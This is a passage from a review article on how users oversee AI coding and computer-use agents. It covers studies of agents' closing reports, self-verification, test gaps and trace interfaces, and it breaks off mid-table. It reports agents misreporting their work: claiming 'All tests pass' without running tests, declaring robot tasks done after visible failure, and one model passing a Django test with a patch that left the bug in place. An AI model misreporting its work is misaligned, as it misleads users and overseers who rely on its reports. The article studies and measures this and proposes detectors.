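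Each of these cases began with a user who noticed something, so they can't show how common the problem is. To measure that, Yang and colleagues drew a random sample of sessions and manually checked the claims in one report from each against the log. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.2%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the log supported, and 100 of those reports contained two or more.

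After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. The times cover only the agent's responses and tool use, so they exclude the user's reading, testing and typing. They also include some time spent finishing work that the user wanted anyway. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions.

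The study doesn't report how often users checked the agent's work or what share of errors they caught. The challenged cases exclude users who accepted a false report without question, and the random sample shows what agents wrote but not what users did next. An unnoticed error probably does more harm than one caught in the same conversation, so 12.7 minutes probably understates the harm.

A program could catch many of these claims before the user sees them. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses an AI model to break a report into separate claims and compare each with the log. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sampled reports, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model found 60% when they just asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The researchers have so far tested the detector only on SWE-chat reports, using their own annotations as the standard. If it performs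 as well elsewhere, it would miss about one unfaithful claim in eight.

### One action in eleven

A report can also be true and tell the user very little. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined all 5,851 sessions in a release of SWE-chat. In the 5,115 that had both a final report and a log, the report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions on average. Much of this omission is unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, and users don't want a report as long as the log. Omissions matter when they include something the user needed to know, such as a deleted test, and a count of actions cannot show whether they do. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by comparing how much of a task's current state a reader can recover from the report and from the record.

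Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also estimated that 35.3% of the claims in the reports had no support in the log, but they draw no conclusion from this figure because that part of the study failed its validation check. They used simple rules to match claims that named a file or command, and an AI model to judge the rest. In a hand check of 99 of the model's verdicts, the model classified 67% of the claims as supported, while the human coder classified 36% as supported. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, which is not much better than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.185, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

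They keep the one-in-eleven figure because a lenient model would link too many actions to the report rather than too few. That reasoning is right on balance, although the model was too strict in 7 of the 99 cases. The failed check is also a reason to be cautious about other studies that use an AI model as the judge. This is less of a concern for OverclaimBench, because the log alone is enough to determine which files the agent opened. Transluce's judge had to assess whole sessions, and Transluce tested it with spot checks and a small set of hand-labeled sessions.

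They also found that when agents stuck to their plans, their reports followed the log. The further agents departed from their plans, the more their reports resembled the plans rather than the log. The measure is coarse, since it reduces plans, logs and reports to sequences of six types of action, such as reading and writing. But the finding suggests that users should not be reassured just because a report matches the agent's original plan.

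### What "I tested it" is worth

Agents sometimes say they tested their work when they didn't. In one session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand, the agent reported "All tests pass" after running only text searches through the test files. Sometimes the agent did test something, but under the wrong conditions, as with the plugin. Sometimes the report contradicts itself. In one of the overclaims in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the agent opened by saying that it had implemented both requested functions, then mentioned that its own tests were failing because a package was missing. A user who read only the first sentence would have been misled.

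Even when an agent does check its work, it misses many errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten command-line agents. For each task, they found the point at which the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt the files as they were then and ran the official tests on them. They then compared the result with what the agent's own check had found.

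The agents checked their first complete solution 99.5% of the time but detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions. When a check found an error, the solution was wrong in 92.7% of cases, but when a check found none, the solution was correct in only 51.5%. An agent's report that it found an error is therefore much stronger evidence than its report that it found none.

The 51.5% partly reflects how hard the tasks were. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that about 31% of first solutions were correct, so a check that found no errors raised the chance of a correct solution to about 52%. On easier work, where 90% of first solutions are correct, a check of the same quality would raise it to about 95%. How much a user should trust "I tested it" therefore depends on how often the agent gets that kind of task right on the first try.

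Checking is still worthwhile for the agents. Although they repaired only about half of the errors they detected, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on average between the first complete solution and the final one. Users are more likely to find the remaining errors by checking something else, because rerunning tests that the agent has just passed will rarely find an error that those tests missed the first time.

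A completion gate is a step added to the agent's loop to improve its checking. When the agent tries to finish, the program sends it back to inspect its changes, run checks or keep working. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such gates with four forms of independent review, in which a separate AI model examines the result and returns its findings to the agent. The comparison used seven coding models and two sets of programming tasks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

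| | Completion gates | Independent review |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in accuracy, Terminal-Bench | +0.7 to +6.0 points | +5.9 to +9.5 points |
| Average change in accuracy, SWE-bench Verified | −0.5 to +6.2 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points |
| Cost relative to no added check, Terminal-Bench | 1.60 to 1.76 times (gates that reject the work) | 1.13 to 1.25 times |
| Cost relative to no added check, SWE-bench Verified | 1.48 to 1.56 times (gates that reject the work) | 1.00 to 1.04 times |

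The best gate did about as well as independent review on SWE-bench Verified, but it cost more. Gates were also less predictable. One that prompted the agent to run and check its work lowered a model's accuracy on Terminal-Bench by 10.7 points. A separate reviewer has the advantage of starting without the agent's assumptions, and in this study it could run its own checks.

"A separate model reviewed this" should therefore count for somewhat more than "I checked this", and a closing report should make clear which happened. How much more is uncertain, because accuracy gains do not show how many wrong results the reviewer missed. Zhang and colleagues measured only whether the work was correct, not whether the agent described it truthfully.

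### Robots that report success after failing

The same problem occurs when the result is a physical object in front of a camera. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had two coding agents control robot arms in 30 simulated tasks, such as building a house from a picture or inserting a graphics card. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra, both newer models than those in OverclaimBench. Each agent decided when it had finished, and a separate program determined whether it had succeeded.

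Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex did so in 70.9%. For a user who reads "done", the more relevant figure is the share of success claims that were false, which was 26.0% for Claude Code and 21.8% for Codex. This share is lower because most attempts succeeded. The published rates imply that about 30% of Claude Code's attempts and 28% of Codex's failed, so a claim of success lowered the chance of failure by only about 4 percentage points for Claude Code and 6 for Codex. The claim was very weak evidence of success because the agents made it after almost every attempt, whether or not the attempt had succeeded.

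Most of the failures were visible in the last camera images that the agent had received before it claimed success. Bai and colleagues showed these images to a fresh AI model for 23 of the tasks, and it recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. For Codex, the fresh model was the same one that had made the claims. The agents had often not looked again before declaring success. Attaching the last images to the report would at least let the user look.

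Bai and colleagues also tried checking individual actions, by telling the agent when a grasp or placement had failed. The share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of success fell from 87.5% to 81.2%, and to 75.0% when the robot also retried the action automatically. With 60 attempts per version, those percentages correspond to 14 of 16 failures, 13 of 16 and 15 of 20, so the differences could easily be chance, and the success rate did not improve. Only a check of the finished house would reveal that a robot had grasped and placed every piece correctly but built the wrong house.

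## Programmers who trusted a passing check

A passing test should be better evidence than an agent's own claim of success, but tests cover only the behavior somebody thought to test. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave programmers incorrect code that passed its tests and recorded what the programmers did before accepting it.

### When people stop evaluating

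The researchers began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI, both students and working professionals, about times when they had accepted output without examining it. The interviewees checked less when little was at stake, when time was short or when the tool had done well before. One had examined an AI system's work closely at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

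Some of this was deliberate and may well have been appropriate checking. In other cases, people noticed the lapse only afterward. One said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it."

Interviewees also described staying busy with an agent without evaluating its work. One said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the programmer's replies were mostly "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Several looked only at the visible result. One did not go through much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working". Someone with that habit would have no reason to look for a defect that caused no visible problem. Twelve people's recollections can't show how common the habit is, but they gave the researchers a specific question for an experiment: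 would programmers look for an error when every visible sign was good?

### Six tasks and a check with stated limits

The experiment had 36 participants aged 19 to 35, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate. Each completed six short tasks, such as building class rosters from check-in records. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function into the participant's file. The participant could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, and ask the agent questions.

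Before participants could submit the code, it had to pass "pre-merge checks", tests whose contents they could not see. The researchers told them that these tests covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Anyone who took a pass as proof that it did was therefore trusting the tests more than the instructions justified.

| Agent's first version | Result of the checks | Tasks per participant |
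|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | 2 |
| Wrong, with a silent defect | Pass | 2 |
| Wrong, with a visible failure | Fail, with a comment that exposes the problem | 2 |

The tasks came in two rounds of three, with one task of each kind per round. Between rounds, participants saw how well their first three solutions had done. After every task, they rated from 1 to 5 how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions and how confident they were that the solution met all the requirements.

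### From an extra check to a repaired defect

One participant did nothing in their last silent-defect task, which left 71 to analyse. In 65 of them (92%), participants did some checking beyond the required tests. In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. They produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 tasks and recognized the defect in 30. They fixed 28 defects (39%), two of them by other routes, including at least one by reading the code.

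| How the task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did extra checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| Examined a relevant risk, but not the one behind the defect | 5 |
| Produced revealing evidence, but did not recognize the defect | 5 |
| Recognized the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the defect by another route | 2 |

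The checking rate was therefore very high, but extra checking led to a repaired defect in only 28 of 65 tasks (43%). Participants did no extra checking in only six tasks. If a reminder had led them to check those six as well as they checked the others, they would have fixed two or three more defects. Far more defects went unrepaired in the 23 tasks with generic checks, such as rerunning the example from the task description or asking the agent to "check" its solution without saying what to examine.

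### Why a generic test misses the refund error

The billing task shows why generic checks fail. The function had to work out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it, when it should have subtracted it. With made-up amounts, three possible tests give these totals:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
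|---|---|---|
| A $50 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a cancelled $30 charge | $50 | $50 |
| A $50 charge and a $50 refund | $0 | $50 |

The second test is sensible, since the task description mentions cancellations, but it cannot reveal this defect. A test with any refund would, and the best one uses an equal charge and refund because the right answer is obviously zero, so the tester is unlikely to misread the result.

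The billing defect was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of 12 participants fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest one. The function in that task had to merge class times that overlapped in the same room, but it also merged back-to-back classes, such as 9 to 10 and 10 to 11. The only error was a `<=` where the code needed `<`, and it would show up only in a test in which one class started exactly when another ended. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it doesn't measure how many errors programmers catch in general.

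### Confidence, time and skill

Participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place (79%). They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed it, with averages of 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Confidence averaged 4.08 even on the hardest task.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing ratings from the same person. Participants who generally rated themselves higher did not clearly spend longer on the tasks or run the code more often. Designers who added the question "How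 carefully did you check this?" to an interface would need to know a user's usual answer to interpret a new one.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Anyone who found a defect also needed time to repair the code and test it again, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others find it. Participants also wasted time on the wrong checks. Almost everyone missed the defect in the back-to-back task, even though they spent an average of 8.7 minutes on it, compared with 6.1 on the billing task.

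Participants also spent more of their time not typing when they fixed a defect (62%) than when they did not (43%), which could mean that they were reading or thinking. The researchers recorded eye movements and heart rate too, but found no reliable sign of a missed defect in either. A product that measured attention by activity alone could easily mistake careful reading for inattention.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The less skilled programmers fixed fewer defects but were no less confident, which is a problem because an agent lets them produce code that they could not have written and may not be able to judge.

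### What changed after feedback and after a failure

Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They did some extra checking about as often in both rounds, in 92% of tasks in the first and 91% in the second, but their checks seem to have become better aimed. The share that examined a relevant risk rose from 50% to 63%, although that rise could be chance.

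Participants also became better at interpreting the evidence. In the first round, they missed the defect in 4 of the 15 tasks where they had produced evidence that revealed it. In the second, they missed it in 1 of 20. The increases in recognizing and fixing defects were statistically clear.

The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The feedback may also have made people suspicious of the experiment. One participant who had failed a task concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions". Participants had their answers marked after three tasks, which seldom happens to programmers at work. Even this feedback did not noticeably reduce confidence, which averaged 4.17 on silent-defect tasks before it and 4.09 after.

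A visible failure may also make people more careful, but the evidence is thin. When a silent defect came right after a task with failed checks, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). The second group had only six people, and the silent defect was always their last task of the round, so tiredness could have contributed. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive.

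Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects in tasks that came before the round's visible failure, and 40% of all those that came after it. The earlier tasks are an imperfect baseline, because in the second round everyone had already seen a failure in the first. Still, most of the gap between 50% and 9% comes from how badly the six people did, and much less from an improvement right after a failure. A team can't count on occasional failed tests to keep its programmers alert.

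### What a pass proves

Bayes' rule shows how much a passing test should change a programmer's estimate. Let p be the share of results that are defective and s the share of those defects that the tests catch, and assume that correct results always pass. The share of passing results that are still defective is then

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose 20 of 100 results are defective and the tests catch 60% of them. The tests stop 12 defective results and let 8 through, along with the 80 correct ones. A pass is useful because it lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to about 9%, but 8 of the 88 results that pass are still wrong.

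That average combines defects the tests catch with defects they miss. Suppose the 12 results that failed were crashes, and the other 8 contain a misread requirement that no test covers. There were 8 of these for every 80 correct results before the tests, and the ratio is the same afterward. The pass is therefore strong evidence that the code doesn't crash but no evidence that the agent understood the requirement.

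In the experiment, the agent's first version passed the checks in four of each participant's six tasks, but two of those four were wrong. Most programmers are probably used to much more reliable checks.

Whether a check is worthwhile (p × d × L > c) depends heavily on how many passing results are wrong. If half are wrong, a five-minute check that leads to a repair for 43% of defects is worthwhile when a missed defect would waste more than about 23 minutes. If 9% are wrong, the threshold is about two hours.

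Participants lost nothing by missing a defect, and one said the tasks "felt low stakes", so it may have been reasonable to stop checking. Their confidence that the code met all the requirements is harder to defend, because they knew the tests were incomplete.

Passing code with this kind of defect also arises without any planting. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Programs often hold text back briefly before displaying it, and a "flush" command makes them send it at once. In one part of Django the command did nothing, and a coding model had to make it work. The official test for the repair took four steps:

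1. Write "Working...".
2. Call flush.
3. Write "OK".
4. Confirm that a flush reached the underlying output at some point.

The model, Qwen3-Coder, left the flush command broken and added a flush to every write. The test passed because the writes in steps 1 and 3 had triggered the flush that step 4 was meant to detect. The model produced the same patch under two sets of instructions and claimed both times to have fixed the problem. A different model repaired the command, and its code passed the same test.

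Gao told the two patches apart by clearing the record after a write and then calling flush on its own. The first patch failed this test, and it also caused a new error with outputs that can write but not flush. Like the test with the equal charge and refund, this one isolated the requirement in question.

Errors of this kind also affect benchmarks for comparing coding agents. In *SWE-bench*, agents try to fix reported problems in real projects, and the projects' tests determine their scores. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches can pass all the project developers' tests and still be incorrect, and traced some of the incorrect patches to vague problem descriptions.

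### Developers' own rules for when to stop checking

Outside the laboratory, programmers have worked out their own rules for when they have checked enough. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. They identified four shortcuts that developers used when reviewing an agent's finished work:

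- If the agent's plan was good, they assumed that the work followed it.
- If the tests passed, they assumed that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output, the agent's reasoning or its summary, and expected any problem to stand out.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent.

*Looks Fine to Me* tested the second shortcut. One developer said that reviewing test results was easier than going through the code. Another argued that the code could become "a complete black box" if people took full responsibility for the tests and could guarantee that the tests captured what the product's designers wanted. Several developers recognized that this approach depends entirely on the quality of the tests. In the billing task, that guarantee would have required somebody to think of refunds, as participants also had to do to find the defect by hand.

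The other shortcuts can also miss mistakes. A plan to "process charges, refunds and cancellations" would look fine whether or not the code subtracted refunds. Skimming is unlikely to reveal one wrong character. Users who trust the agent on unfamiliar tasks check least where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers were similar. Comparing answers is better than trusting one agent, but it fails if both misread the prompt in the same way.

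Developers used these shortcuts selectively. One approved "every single line" of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having more output than anyone can read. They did not measure how many errors got through, so the interviews show what developers rely on but not how well it works.

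A second field study is more reassuring. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. ("Vibe coding" means trusting an AI's code without carefully reviewing it.) Nine of the 13 were working within their own expertise, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. Three others, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, let the agent lead the implementation and did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions closely and tested the running program.

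Both studies suggest that developers rely on visible behavior when the work is unfamiliar. The difference in thoroughness may have come partly from the method, since developers probably check more carefully when a researcher is watching. Huang and colleagues planted no errors either, and a developer can read every line and still miss the difference between `<` and `<=`.

Larger surveys find that most people run the code and far fewer test it systematically. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, 73% said they ran AI-generated code and checked the output, while 27% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly before running it. All but one respondent had at some time accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. That figure covers each person's whole experience with AI, so it shows that such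 bugs are familiar but not how often they occur.

Developers also differ in whether they watch the agent while it works. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of the developers surveyed said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely did this. These developers tended to hand over small tasks, which left little to watch and made a review at the end more practical.

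### Reviewers who say that tests are not enough

People who review code for a living say they are wary of this cue. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about pull requests, which are proposed changes that a reviewer must approve before they enter a project. Each answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

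| Reviewers' answers | Written by a person | Written mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behavior are the usual reason to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases is the usual reason to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block approval if part of the change remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Only 15% said they would accept non-trivial logic from an AI because the tests passed. "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code," one respondent wrote. Reviewers complained of shallow tests and of code that looked convincing but hid a subtle mistake.

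These answers are almost the opposite of what happened in many of the silent-defect tasks. But the settings differ, since a reviewer who approves a change may have to answer for it later, and the survey's respondents were generally more experienced than the experiment's participants.

But the answers also describe what people intend to do, and they may not act that way. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labeled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, and they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. A reviewer who does intend to reason through the critical cases still has to think of the right ones. In the experiment, participants examined a relevant risk in 40 tasks and chose the wrong risk in five of them.

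### Judging tests that an AI has written

Reviewers who don't trust the tests could read them, since tests are usually shorter than the code. This works only if reviewers can tell a good test from a bad one. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) examined this with 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it is false. Each participant saw up to ten short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and decided whether the assertion described the function correctly.

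Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took an average of 97 seconds when they wrongly accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one.

The gap was widest for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion gave [1, 1] as the expected result. Only 10% of those who saw it noticed the mistake, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

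Adding a plain-English comment did not improve participants' accuracy, even when the comment matched the assertion exactly. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required may have reduced accuracy. Participants were right 54% of the time with these comments and 63% with no comment, although only the drop relative to exact comments was statistically clear. They were also more confident with the incomplete comments (4.25 against 3.99). An agent's closing report that describes a test loosely could have the same effect.

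Experience did not predict accuracy in this study, though it did in *Looks Fine to Me*, possibly because these programmers only had to judge an assertion they were shown, while participants in the other study had to think of a test that nobody had written.

The 49% figure has limited relevance to passing tests because the incorrect assertions in this study rejected correct results. In practice, they would make good code fail. That would be a nuisance, but users would see the failure unless the agent changed the code to satisfy the bad test. Defects can pass unnoticed when an assertion is correct but incomplete.

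Kaufman and colleagues also asked participants to rate how fully each assertion captured the function's behavior. For correct assertions, the ratings were only weakly correlated with the share of bugs the assertion could detect (0.18, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Programmers had some sense of which assertions were stronger, but too little to estimate what a passing assertion had left unchecked.

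### Showing which requirements no test covers

Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future systems explain what a passing check establishes, point out requirements that no test covers, and help users create and interpret tests of their own. They did not build or evaluate such a system. For the billing task, and assuming that the hidden tests covered charges and cancellations, it might replace a bare "Passed" with something like this:

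> Passed: adds approved charges, ignores cancelled charges.
> Not tested: subtracts refunds.

The results suggest that a line about refunds could have helped in at most 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. In those 34, participants never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and the line would have told them where to look. In the other nine, they had the evidence but either did not recognize the defect or failed to fix it, so they would have needed a different kind of help.

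The display needs a way to find the gaps. The usual measure of test coverage counts which lines of code the tests run. It cannot reveal a requirement that the agent forgot to implement, because that requirement has no code to count. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes a measure that starts from the user's request and uses a language model to link each requirement to the tests that exercise it. In one example with three requirements, two tests cover the first two, and only a third test covers the last. Without that third test, the method would flag the last requirement as uncovered.

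Such a list can overstate what the tests cover. The official Django test called the flush command but could not show whether it worked, so a display might well have listed flushing as tested. "A test calls flush" would be a safer description than "flush works". The list might also omit cases that the request never mentions, such as back-to-back classes when the request mentions only overlaps. A list that shows no gaps could then make users more confident than the word "Passed" alone would have.

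Users would also have to turn a flagged gap into a test. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. It compared novices who used a general AI tool with novices who used TestCompass, which recommends what to test but leaves the writing to the user. On one task, tests written with TestCompass covered 85% of the requirements on average and tests written with general AI covered 91%, a difference that could be due to chance. The TestCompass group also needed fewer tests.

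The study measured which requirements the novices' tests covered, but a test can cover a requirement without exposing a defect in it. To test the proposed display, researchers would have to give programmers the same silently defective code with and without the "Not tested" line and count the defects they fix. They should also include correct code, because the line would appear there too, and each needless check would use up some of the time the agent had saved.

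## Step-by-step records of a computer-use agent's work

Most tasks people give computer-use agents have no tests, so users have to judge the result from the agent's closing report or the trace of its steps. A trace can include every step, but someone has to read it. A closing report leaves out most of the steps. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an AI model reconstruct coding agents' logs from the reports alone, it recovered only about a fifth of the actions, counted by type.

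*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people find an agent's mistakes using step-by-step records of its work. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

### What users of Magentic-UI see

The studies used Magentic-UI, an open-source agent that Microsoft Research introduced in *Magentic-UI* (2025) as a prototype for studying human oversight. Its interface shows:

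- the plan, a list of steps that the user can edit before the agent starts
- the actions, each described in text
- summaries of groups of actions
- screenshots, along with a live view of the browser while the agent works
- the final answer, with a summary of how the agent reached it

An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. The agent writes all the text, so only the screenshots and the live view show directly what happened in the browser.

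### Three items in the log, two in the cart

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as people might at work. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Wrong outcomes | A mistake that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | An item was missing from the cart |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll through the appetizer section |
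| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent guessed a child's ticket price |

In the one failed pizza order, a participant decided to add garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The log had the same flaw as the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, and checking the cart would have revealed the error.

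The error in the recipe task is harder to see in a trace. A trace lists only the actions the agent took, so if the agent never read a section, the user has to notice that the step is missing.

In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent guessed the child's price. Three of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

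Participants varied widely in how carefully they checked. Several looked at the trace only if the final answer seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, said this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it."

The length of the trace discouraged checking. Nine of the 12 found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to interpret. Eight wanted to do something else while the slow agent worked, but they would then return to a long record of events they had not seen. *HANSEL* (2026) also warns that full execution records can overwhelm users, and proposes interactive evidence pages instead.

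### Three ways to shorten the record

For the second study, the researchers summarized the traces of finished tasks in three designs:

- **Flowchart** shows the main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation** is a short text that justifies the answer and outlines the process. Underlined phrases open the relevant screenshots.
- **Specification** is a checklist of requirements that the answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made. If the user wants a train ticket for a Friday, one requirement is that the search covers Fridays. In a museum membership task, one assumption was that the family would bring no guests.

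The full trace remained available beside each design. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were right. They could also say they had too little information, which the researchers counted as correct for some tasks. Each design came with one right answer and two wrong ones.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments of wrong answers | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
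| Correct judgments of right answers | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average time per answer | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average preference rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

(The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages.)

Specification did best on error finding and preference, but this is weak evidence that the design was responsible. Each design was tested on different tasks, and a gap of six answers out of 23 could be chance even with identical tasks. The tasks may also have favored Specification and Citation, because each had a wrong answer in which the agent claimed to have found nothing, such as no gym with early fitness classes near a Manhattan park. Many people would doubt such a claim in any format. Neither of the wrong answers in the Flowchart set made one.

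Magentic-UI's original interface came last in the preference ranking, with an average of 3.00. But when the researchers asked eight participants which version would best help them validate an answer, the original came first because of its detail. People apparently recognized that the detail was useful for checking but still preferred not to work through it.

### When a reasonable process passes for a right answer

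Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues see this reasoning as a main cause of overreliance, and it would explain why Flowchart did worst, since that design emphasizes the process and can hide mistakes within a step.

One of the tasks asked for the worst-rated series with Ted Danson that had more than one season and was available on Amazon Prime Video. The agent answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the right answer was *CSI: Cyber*. A sensible process for this task is to list Danson's series, drop those that don't qualify and compare the ratings of the rest. A summary of these steps would look just as sensible if the agent had missed a series or misread a rating. Because a sensible-looking process often accompanies wrong answers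 too, it should lower a user's estimate of the chance of error only a little.

A process that looks bad is more informative than one that looks good. In one task, the agent had to find hikes in Yellowstone that people with children had recommended. One participant saw that the flowchart had no step for checking whether reviewers had children, and correctly rejected the answer.

What participants wrote doesn't prove that the process misled them, because people may accept an answer first and then find the steps behind it reasonable. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) supports this possibility. It found that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning was flawed, and that those who agreed tended to miss the flaws.

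Experiments that show the AI's reasoning to only some participants are better evidence of cause. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant fact and knew that the AI lacked it. Showing them the AI's reasoning increased how often their final decisions agreed with the AI, from 77.3% with no reasoning to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with a long version.

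In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations on people who could not easily check the answers. They recruited 25 high school graduates for each type of explanation to judge AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
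|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The model's reasoning helped people accept right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones. This only partly supports the proposed mechanism, because people accepted no more wrong answers with the reasoning than with no explanation. The one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, but by only 4 points. Only the arguments for and against helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

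### Feeling lost without the process

Hiding the process also causes problems. One participant found the context "very torn apart" with Specification, and people using it went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for Flowchart and two for Citation. Another participant explained that an early mistake shows that everything after it is unreliable, which is hard to see when a summary presents the steps out of order.

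Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this discomfort may have helped by making people think harder. The longer times and extra visits to the trace fit that idea. If it is right, a more convenient version of Specification could lose some of its advantage.

### An interface built on requirements and assumptions

For the third study, the researchers combined Specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green checkmark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red X if the evidence contradicted it. The agent's assumptions appeared below the requirements. Selecting an item scrolled to the passage and screenshot it was based on, with the relevant part highlighted.

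Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the standard one. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could also browse the web and had about five minutes per answer.

| | Standard interface | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
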